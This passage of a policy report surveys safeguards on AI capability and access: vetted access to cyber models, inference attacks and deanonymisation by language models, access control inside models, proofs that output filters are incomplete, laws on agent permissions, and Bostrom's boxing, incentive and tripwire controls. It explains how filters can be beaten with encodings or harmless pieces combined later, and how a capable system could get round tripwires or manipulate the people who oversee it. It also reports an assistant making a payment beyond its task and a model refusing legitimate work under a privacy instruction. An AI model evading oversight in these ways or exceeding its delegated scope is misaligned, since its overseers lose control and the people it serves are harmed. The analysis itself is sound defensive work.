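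OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, relies more on identity. As first announced, it let individuals verify who they were and let companies request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model for defensive work could apply to a smaller, invitation-only programme. Approved users were still banned from harmful uses, such as stealing data or spreading malware.

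A provider can check a customer's identity more easily than their purpose. It can confirm that a customer works for a security company, but a request to test a server looks much the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it, and the provider usually cannot see what the owner has authorised. Approval narrows the group of people who could misuse the model and makes misuse easier to trace, but each approved user still has permission to do far more than any single job requires.

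Removing safeguards for approved users also removes a protection against the model's own mistakes, as the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026 showed. Anthropic said in August it was preparing practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, similar to those it now asks outside testers to follow.

### Who is left out and who decides

Vetted access can keep out people who would use a model for defence. Large companies have staff who can complete an application, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not. Moonshot makes a related argument for publishing weights, that an open model can help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier considers this argument serious.

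Access can also depend on nationality. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. A hospital outside the United States may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers, but under such a rule it would have to wait for someone else to find the software's flaws.

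Supporters of vetted access can point out that a wider release also helps attackers, who need only one unpatched flaw. Giving software makers a head start lets them issue a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including users who never had access to the model. Public models with classifiers also remain available for much ordinary security work, although a classifier that blocks attack code will sometimes block a defender who needs to show that a flaw is real.

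The other objection is that structured access gives a private company the power to decide who counts as a legitimate user. The company may favour its own customers or exclude a competitor. It can also change the rules for everyone. In December 2026, Anthropic announced that no customer would be allowed to use Claude to look for ways to break encryption. Martin reports that this followed accounts of pressure on AI companies from the US National Security Agency. Researchers who study encryption to strengthen it would also lose the tool.

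However, somebody has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to give to everyone. A developer that publishes weights also decides for other people, and it cannot reverse that decision. Restrictions can at least be corrected if they prove unfair, especially if the developer publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the company. The case for restricting access is stronger than the case for letting developers choose who gets it, because an independent body could do the vetting.

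### Open models a few months behind

Even a well-run vetting scheme keeps an ability from unvetted users only until an open-weight model has it too. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the estimate. Mythos 5 appeared in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on simulated corporate networks. On a small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither got through the most difficult network. With so few attempts, these small differences are weak evidence that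 either model is better.

Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The results show that Moonshot's data removal took away little of Kimi's ability to attack networks. They do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company, because the test networks had no staff defending them.

The gap had recently looked larger on some measures. The US standards agency NIST scored Kimi K3, the predecessor, at 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 took full control in none of 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20.

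The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models for that comparison. The public versions have them on, so ordinary customers could not freely use the ability that the test measured. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A closed model can therefore be more dangerous than K3 in a laboratory but less useful to a criminal who has no approved access.

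A delay of several months has some value if defenders use it. AISI describes this delay as advance notice of when an ability will become available without a closed developer's protections. During that time, software makers with early access can look for the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. Systems that take years to replace, such as old hospital equipment, benefit much less.

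The delay also gives developers of open models time to decide what to publish. Moonshot says its principle is that its open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that principle, the limit rises whenever a developer of closed models releases a stronger one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will probably have the abilities of the best closed models of late 2026.

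## Can a system be stopped from inferring what it may not read?

Data filtering and vetted access deal with knowledge that a model gains in training. A model can also work out facts from the material an operator gives it, including facts in records it may not read. Suppose the company keeps the payroll file from the office assistant but lets it read planning documents. One document gives the average salary of a ten-person team as $50,000. Another gives the average for the nine members other than Ana as $48,000. The assistant can then calculate what Ana earns:

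(10 × $50,000) − (9 × $48,000) = $500,000 − $432,000 = $68,000

The assistant had permission to read both documents. It has broken no access rule, yet it now knows an entry in the payroll file.

### The inference problem in databases

Database researchers call this the inference problem. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) surveyed defences that census agencies and computer scientists had developed. Statistical databases are supposed to provide statistics about groups without revealing anything about individuals. A hospital, for instance, might let doctors open a patient's record but give administrators only summaries.

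*Data Security*, an early survey from Purdue University, treats inference controls as a separate safeguard from access controls, encryption, and controls on where data may flow. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton set the demanding goal that no sequence of questions to a census database should reveal exact information about any individual. Checking each question by itself cannot achieve this, because the second average for Ana's team is harmless unless somebody already has the first.

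Refusing questions about very small groups would not protect Ana, because the two groups have ten and nine members. A database can also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone, but *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that in almost all databases, a user can still recover a refused statistic from the answers to at most six permitted questions. The paper concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still leave its confidential records exposed.

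### What language models add

Thuraisingham, Cadenhead and colleagues point out that what a user can infer also depends on what the user already knew. A language model has a great deal of such knowledge. It can also work from ordinary prose, whereas the older methods needed data in tables and someone skilled enough to analyse it.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how much nine models could infer about people from their Reddit comments. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

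The team collected 5,814 comments from 520 profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels the labellers were reasonably sure of. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. After the team ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed the place names it detected, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right. The labellers also inferred these attributes from the comments, so the figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not with confirmed facts.

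Models can also combine facts from separate training documents, so a developer who filters out every statement of a dangerous fact might still leave the clues to it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with harmless facts. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". No document identified any of these places, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the place it was paired with. When the researchers asked which city a name stood for, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

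The study had five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four given to both. In the fifth, GPT-3.5 learned simple mathematical functions from examples and could often write down the rule, but it struggled with more complicated ones. The researchers considered the ability too unreliable for models of that time to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. The training data was also far more orderly than the text developers use to build a model. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe behaviour that their training examples had only demonstrated.

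### What later models can do

More recent tests go beyond guessing attributes to identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then gave the profiles to an agent with web access. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

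All 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, which let the researchers check the answers. People who hide their identities more carefully would probably be harder to find. The researchers argue that models have mainly made identification cheaper, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues.

An agent may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of small tables, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person appearing in both. Some requests were for ordinary analysis, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. Others were to find a particular customer in the anonymised table. The team then repeated the tests with an instruction to protect privacy. The task score measures how often the model completed the requested work, up to a maximum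 of 1.

| Request | Model | People linked | With privacy instruction | Task score | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Find a particular customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The instruction worked well, but it also made Claude 4.5 refuse much legitimate work that involved comparing the tables. The instruction affects whether a model makes or reports a link, but the information that makes the link possible is still there, so a different prompt could bring the behaviour back.

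AI systems still infer some personal details better than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) found that 90% of inferences about the languages a user spoke received high scores, compared with 45% of those about family composition. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of only three survey answers, reports that six models, five of them at or near the frontier in mid-2026, misjudged the writers' ages with poorly calibrated confidence. Wrong inferences can also do harm if a company acts on them.

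### Matching answers to a user's entitlements

Many companies connect a model to a search tool that finds relevant passages in their documents and adds them to the prompt. Employees have different access rights, so the usual approach is to filter the passages first. The search tool checks the person asking against each document's access list and returns only passages that person could have opened directly. The check has to use the employee's permissions, not the assistant's. Otherwise the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of anyone allowed to talk to it.

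If the filter works, an employee cannot persuade the model to quote the payroll file, because the text never reaches the model. The filter does not block the two averages, because the employee may read them. It also fails if someone pastes Ana's salary into a document that more people may read. An agent's memory needs the same protection, since *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes attacks that make agents reveal other users' stored records.

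Filtering documents does not help if the company has trained the model on them, because the knowledge is then in the model's parameters. One answer is to train separate parts of the model for separate groups of users. *Permit* (2026) cites several designs for access control inside models, including *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025). In that design, the company trains a small add-on for each access domain, such as payroll or legal work, and software activates only the add-ons that match the user's entitlements.

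Dividing up an existing model is harder. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general abilities without making the model worse. It instead proposes steering the model's internal signals according to the user's permissions. Add-ons avoid some of this difficulty because the company separates the data before training on it.

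*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the knowledge in one model and protects part of it with a key, a secret string of ten random tokens. The team trained models to answer restricted questions only when the prompt contained the key, and tested them on medical knowledge and on facts about invented authors. The models refused every restricted question when the team tried wrong keys.

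On the medical questions, the three models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. On the questions about invented authors, they scored from 94.8% to 98.1%, which is less impressive because a model that answered every question would have scored 90.9%. The reported precision and recall imply that the models answered between about 1% and 17% of the restricted questions about authors when the prompt had no key.

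| Method | What it stops | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents before the model sees them | Text from documents the user may not open | Facts that follow from permitted documents; anything the model learned in training |
| Separate add-ons | Knowledge found only in another domain's training data | Facts that follow from permitted domains; knowledge in the shared model |
| A secret key, as in SudoLM | Most direct questions from users without the key | Restricted knowledge, if the trained refusal fails or someone shares the key |

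SudoLM's key is text in the prompt, and the model itself determines whether the key grants access, whereas document filters and add-ons rely on software outside the model to control access. SudoLM also has only two levels of access, so it could not distinguish a payroll clerk from a lawyer.

### Harmless answers that add up

None of these methods prevents a user from combining permitted facts. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the general problem unsolved. It suggests recording which sources contributed to an answer, forbidding particular combinations, and tracking how each result depends on earlier ones. In one system it cites, such tracking raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. A company still has to know which combinations to forbid, and it may not realise that two averages reveal a salary until someone has used them to calculate it.

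*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether models could recognise dangerous combinations themselves. In each of its 119 scenarios, several agents held part of the data, and a questioner could reach a conclusion only by combining their answers. Some conclusions were sensitive and others harmless. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents based on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked only 31% to 39% of sensitive queries.

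When each agent also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn, the share of sensitive queries they blocked rose to between 89% and 97%, but they completed only 53% to 62% of the harmless tasks. Letting the agents share their records of earlier questions and giving each a veto was a better compromise. They blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive queries and completed 66% to 70% of harmless tasks.

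*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) is more reassuring: among 172,949 pairs, it confirmed no case where two agents' messages together revealed a secret that neither agent possessed. An automated judge had flagged 503 possible cases, but an audit rejected them all. Patil and colleagues, by contrast, ensured that the pieces determined the answer and gave the questioner a correct plan for combining them. Their results show what a well-informed questioner could achieve, while the later study suggests that such combinations may seldom arise by chance.

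### Why a filter on answers cannot be complete

A company could instead let the model read everything and have a filter refuse answers with a forbidden meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such filter can be complete. One part of their argument is about encoded answers:

1. A forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it.
2. The filter does not know which codes the reader knows.
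3. For any forbidden text x and any permitted text y, there is a reversible code g that turns x into y, so that g(x) = y.
4. When the filter sees y, it therefore cannot rule out that y is x in code.

If the filter must never let forbidden content through, it must also block y. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter must block everything unless nothing was forbidden.

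The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when doing this, but expected tools for running programs to help. Agents now use such tools routinely, so the assumption has become more realistic. The proof also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. The strict result does not cover filters that also check the user's request, which might detect an instruction to use a code, or methods that examine a model's internal signals.

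The standard is also absolute, because a single missed answer counts as failure. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how often a good filter would fail. A filter that blocks most attempts can still be useful, especially if the provider can suspend a user who keeps trying.

The other part of the argument depends less on what the filter can see. A forbidden whole, w, may consist of permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that joins them:

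w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

For Ana's salary, the pieces are the two averages and the structure is a subtraction. A user could request each average in a separate conversation, and a filter that checks requests one at a time would have no grounds to block either. Giving the filter a history of the user's requests would help, but the user might have obtained one of the averages elsewhere.

The user needs to know the structure, and the pieces have to contain something new. Any secret document consists of letters, but a model that supplies the alphabet has revealed nothing about its contents. For a complicated secret, the structure may be the hardest part to find. That difficulty offers less protection than it seems to, because the user may be able to get the structure from the model too, as Glukhov and colleagues note.

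One recommendation is to treat the problem as computer security, with access controls that separate trusted users and sources from untrusted ones, much as information-flow labels do. This can keep dangerous text away from sensitive tools, but it does not solve the inference problem, because an access rule allowed both averages.

### Limiting how much leaks

A system that cannot prevent every inference may still be able to limit how much anyone learns. Glukhov and colleagues point out that even if a filter permitted only two possible answers, a user could extract a secret one bit at a time. But n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so capping the number of answers limits what they can reveal. If Ana's salary is one of 128 whole thousands of dollars, seven answers are enough to find it, while three answers that each halve the list leave 16 candidates. The cap has to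 apply to the record rather than to each user, because several users could pool their answers.

Statistical databases can also give approximate answers. Denning proposed calculating each statistic from a random sample of the matching records, so that a questioner cannot control exactly whom it covers. The answers become more accurate as the group grows, while singling out one person becomes harder. *Microdata disclosure limitation in statistical databases* found that neither random samples nor limits on group size gave adequate security alone, and analysed a combination of the two.

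Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, puts a number on the protection. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces the published answer. For every set of possible answers S, the procedure must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less any answer can depend on one person. With ε = 1, no answer is more than about 2.7 times as likely under Ana's real salary as under any other.

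A common method is to add random noise in proportion to how much one person's data could change the answer. Suppose salaries range from zero to $100,000. Changing Ana's salary could move the average of her ten-person team by at most $10,000, so with ε = 1 the noise would have an average size of $10,000. For the average of the other nine salaries, the noise would have an average size of about $11,100. Anyone who repeated the subtraction would multiply the first error by ten and the second by nine, and their estimate of Ana's salary would be off by $150,000 on average.

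The published averages would also be of little use to a manager planning the team's budget. But in a company of 10,000 people, the same protection would add only about $10 of noise to the average salary. Differential privacy therefore works best for statistics about large groups, and is much less accurate for the small teams that office documents often describe.

Each additional answer reveals a little more. If two answers each have ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. An operator has to set a total budget and stop giving new answers when it runs out, even to people with good reasons to ask.

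The company could use differential privacy for a tool that answers the assistant's statistical questions about pay, provided it also removed the exact averages from the planning documents. But the noise it adds would ruin a contract or an invoice, because the assistant needs the exact words and amounts. Differential privacy also limits only what an answer reveals because of Ana's own record. If everyone in her grade earns $68,000 and the company publishes its pay scale, the assistant can infer her salary without using her record.

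## What do standards and laws require?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to use the safeguards described so far. Governments and standards bodies have published a good deal of advice about agents' permissions, but there are fewer binding laws, and most of them cover other subjects.

### Duties in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities that grew out of an AI safety meeting in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, the first of which is least privilege. Under this principle, an agent's permissions should fit its current task and change as the task does, and anything more should require explicit authorisation.

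They also divide the work between the companies that develop agents, the organisations that deploy them and the cloud platforms that run them. The table shows the main duties under three of the principles.

| | Least privilege | Identity | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | Fit permissions to the current task; check tool access before a call runs | Build credentials that prove who authorised the agent and for what | Log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning |
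| Deployers | Adapt the limits to their own setting; decide which actions need fresh authorisation | Manage credentials, and check them again when the agent or its model changes | Protect the logs from tampering; set up alerts |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and networks | Tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that stolen ones fail elsewhere | No separate duty |

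The office assistant's seller would have to make it possible to limit permissions to a single bill. The company using the assistant would set the $5,000 cap and decide when a manager must authorise more. The cloud platform would isolate any code the assistant runs. A small company depends heavily on the seller because it can only switch on limits the seller has built.

The Consensus is not binding. It describes its findings on agents as exploratory and acknowledges that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, although several governments recommend it.

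### Advice from governments and OWASP

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives some of the most specific advice in its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It tells developers to apply least privilege to the tools each agent can use, and to enforce the limits through authentication and authorisation. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user has chosen to review. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the authority recommends running the off switch on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

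Cyber security agencies give similar advice. A draft from Singapore's agency advises organisations to set permissions separately for each agent in a system. China's industry ministry recommends that deployers never let agents use administrator privileges. Several national agencies also issued joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The Consensus draws on this guidance for its list of hazards, which begins with an agent that gains or uses more access than its task requires.

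OWASP calls a closely related problem "excessive agency" in its list of the main risks in applications built on language models. It traces the problem to three causes, each of which has its own remedy:

- **Too many functions.** The office assistant has a tool for editing the supplier list, although it only needs to pay bills. The company should remove the tool.
- **Too many permissions.** The payment tool's bank key also works for the payroll account. The company should replace the key with a narrower one.
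- **Too much autonomy.** The assistant makes large payments without anyone confirming them. The company should add an approval step.

OWASP has since published a separate list for agents. Its guide to threats against agents recommends checking tool access before each call, limiting how often an agent can call its tools, and watching for attempts to get around the limits.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

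The US standards agency NIST is still working out its advice on agents. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also asked how an agent could prove its authority to act and, returning to the inference problem, how software could decide whether a user may see an answer that the agent has combined from several sources.

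The draft proposed a project to demonstrate solutions with commercially available products and publish a practice guide. The project would initially cover agents inside organisations, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, such as one a supplier sends to negotiate with the office assistant.

The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November. The announcement still described the demonstration project as planned.

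In the meantime, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff blog post, warns against giving agents a person's password or a long-lived key, because anyone who obtains such a key can use it. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, and narrow credentials that expire quickly. Some of the necessary standards already exist. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf at another service, allows much more detailed authorisations than the usual broad categories. An authorisation could cover one payment to the printer instead of payments in general.

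In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) continued the blog series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Another NIST project would adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply to their own systems. It proposes separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed neither set as published. The project's name changed that month, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Once finished, the controls could have more authority than a blog post, at least for federal agencies.

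### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its human-oversight duty (Article 14) covers only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not be high-risk. If a company also used it to rank job applicants, the duty would apply to that use.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically.

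Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle by requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 does not specify which tools or accounts a system may use, so an agent could hold more permissions than it needs and still have a working stop button. Article 14 also relies on people who may approve actions too readily. The Act's separate risk-management duty may push suppliers towards narrower permissions.

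Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

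### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the payments news site The Paypers, lists its main duties as publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks but have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

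Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of these duties directly limits what an agent may do. California's framework deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An ordinary agent error, such as paying the wrong supplier, falls far below that threshold.

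The California law can still affect permissions indirectly. A large developer faces a penalty if it breaks its own published framework, so the state can enforce any commitment in the framework to limit agents' access. But the developer decides whether to make that commitment, and the commitment does not bind another company that later connects the model to its own bank account.

### Who answers for a permitted mistake

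Suppose the office assistant is told to pay the printing bill, but also pays the $3,000 invoice that the company disputes. It has exceeded its authorised scope but not its permissions. The assistant cannot compensate anyone, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible.

Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that starts with the user and passes to the organisation that deploys the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. Legitimate authority starts with the user, but the deploying organisation takes on operational responsibility because it chooses the tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. On this view, the company should answer first for the disputed payment and could not blame the manager for a general payment permission that the manager did not set.

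The company might then have a complaint against the seller. Under the division of duties in the Singapore Consensus, the company would be mainly at fault if the assistant had a setting to limit payments to one bill and the company left it off. If the assistant had no such setting, the seller would bear more of the responsibility. The Consensus does not settle legal liability, however, and it describes methods for assigning responsibility and pricing insurance for agents as being at an early stage.

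In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST about agent security. They expect that if NIST publishes a voluntary standard, courts will treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. Government buyers and insurers may also require it. Ignoring the standard would not break the law, but it could make it harder for a company to defend itself against a negligence claim or get insurance.

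The harm may also go unreported. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. In the printing example, nobody stole a password or broke into an account. An organisation that counts only break-ins would not record the incident, even though the agent did something its user never meant to allow.

### What an auditor could check

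Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions from start to finish.

Their description of a tool call has seven parts, which together could also serve as an audit record. The table shows each part for the disputed payment.

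| Part of the record | Disputed payment |
|---|---|
| Chain of delegation | Manager, company, office assistant, payment tool |
| Operation | Make a payment |
| Target | The company's account at the payment service |
| Arguments | The disputed supplier's account; $3,000 |
| Delegated scope | Pay the month's printing bill |
| Time and session | The session that began with the manager's request |
| Source of the content | An invoice attached to the supplier's email |

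An auditor who saw only the operation, target and arguments would find a valid payment below the cap. The auditor could see the problem from the delegated scope, and the source of the content would help to explain it. The system has to save the scope when the manager gives the instruction, because otherwise an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did but not whether anyone meant to allow it.

An auditor can also use permission records to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used, and ask why the unused ones remain. A rarely used permission may still be needed, for instance at the end of the financial year. The auditor should also test whether the limits hold, since OpenCode's plan mode left the agent with as much authority as its build mode.

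The auditor can check delegation by confirming that each sub-agent's permissions fall within those of the agent that started it. This is impossible if agents share a person's credentials. NIST warns that sharing undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action even if they deny it. If the assistant used the manager's password, the bank's log would list the assistant's actions under the manager's name.

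Logs need protection too, because an agent or an employee might alter them. One common method links the entries. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a function that turns any text into a short digital fingerprint, the system stores:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the edit. The method cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. Detailed logs also create a risk, because they may contain the private data that the permissions were meant to protect.

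The Consensus calls for logs to include an agent's reasoning, such as the plans it rejected. Written reasoning may help an investigator, but it is weaker evidence than a record of tool calls because it does not always reflect how the model reached a decision.

### Should permission audits be compulsory?

The case for compulsory audits starts with the fact that available safeguards often go unused. The Singapore Consensus points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability. It does not specifically propose an audit of permissions, but such an audit would address a part of the problem that outsiders can inspect. It would also give customers some protection against sellers' unsupported claims.

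Opponents of fixed rules argue that the technology is changing too quickly. In the comments that Wallsten and Lam reviewed, trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that varies with the risk and does not prescribe particular methods. The most common request was that NIST extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. An association of app developers warned that rules written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

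Wallsten and Lam add that a standard can favour the company whose design it adopts, because every competitor must then build to it. They do not think one company is likely to capture the standard-setting process at present, since many firms supply different parts of an agent system. They also doubt that voluntary standards avoid this problem, because they tend to become compulsory in practice.

The worry about outdated rules applies more to rules that name a particular protocol or product than to the underlying principles. NIST's staff describe shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access as problems that have troubled security specialists for decades, and the principle of least privilege dates from the 1970s. A law could require a company to show who authorised an agent's actions and why the agent holds each permission, without specifying the software.

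Timing is a harder problem because some agents exist only for a single task and an AGENTCAP token lasts 30 seconds. An annual auditor could not inspect most permissions while they were in use, so the auditor would have to examine the rules for granting them and test a sample of the records. A company could still pass with complete records and a poor policy, such as a cap far above what any task needs.

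A legislature would also have to choose whom to audit. Illinois chose large model developers, which spares small companies the cost. But the organisations that deploy agents often decide which accounts and files those agents can reach, so auditing only the developer could miss the most important permissions.

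## Does the separation hold for a system more capable than its overseers?

To judge whether an agent needs a permission, an auditor must understand what the agent could do with it. An older debate is about what would happen if a system understood its options far better than the people in charge of it. Much of that debate predates chatbots and concerns superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

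Nobody has a good way to measure how close a system is to that point. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a capability-control gap at time t:

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

The first term stands for what AI systems can do, and the second for people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The paper acknowledges that neither term has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand. It also says that the gap can widen while safeguards still have an adequate margin, and that a fairly limited system can be hard to control if it helps make important decisions.

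### Bostrom's four methods

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists four methods of capability control and contrasts them with motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals.

| Method | What the operator does | Bostrom's main doubt | Closest current safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Restricts the system's physical contact with the world, or the information that goes in and out | The system could manipulate the people at the boundary | Sandboxes and limits on tools |
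| Incentives | Arranges the surroundings so that cooperating serves the system's own goals | The system may not trust people to deliver the reward | No close counterpart |
| Stunting | Gives the system slow hardware, little memory or little data | Too much makes the system useless, and too little leaves it dangerous | Data filtering and unlearning |
| Tripwires | Looks for warning signs and shuts the system down if they appear | The system could get around them, and developers may lose patience with them | Live monitors that end a run |

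A box can leak in ways its builders did not consider. A summary of Bostrom's chapter, published by the technology think tank IEET, gives the example of a sealed computer that sends radio signals by moving electrons in its processors. A metal shield might stop that. The strictest box would accept typed questions and return only "yes" or "no". Bostrom doubts that any box can be perfect, because every exchange with a person gives the system a chance to influence that person.

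The incentive method is the least familiar. In one version, the system values nothing but reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. Its operators release them one at a time, and destroy them if the system tries to seize them. The next token is always worth 99% of the reward still to come, or 99 points out of 100. If the system cooperates, it runs less than a 1% risk of losing each token. If it defects, it runs at least a 2% risk of losing the next one. Its expected rewards are then:

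- **Cooperating:** at least (0.99 × 99) + (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 98.99 points from the next two tokens
- **Defecting:** at most (0.98 × 99) + 1 = 98.02 points, even if it secures every later token

The system does better by cooperating, but only if it believes these numbers. It might take its own precautions in case its operators make a mistake or lose their positions. The operators might also reward results that look good but harm them.

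Stunting a system by withholding data is subject to the inference problem. Bostrom considers a system allowed to study only peptide chemistry, and warns that a powerful mind could work out a great deal from data that looks narrow to its operators.

Tripwires can react to attempts to leave the box, to sudden gains in ability, or to suspicious changes in the system's internal processing. *Superintelligence 13*, notes from an online reading group on the book, mentions combining them with "honey pots", baits that tempt a badly behaved system into revealing itself.

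### Why Bostrom calls these methods supplements

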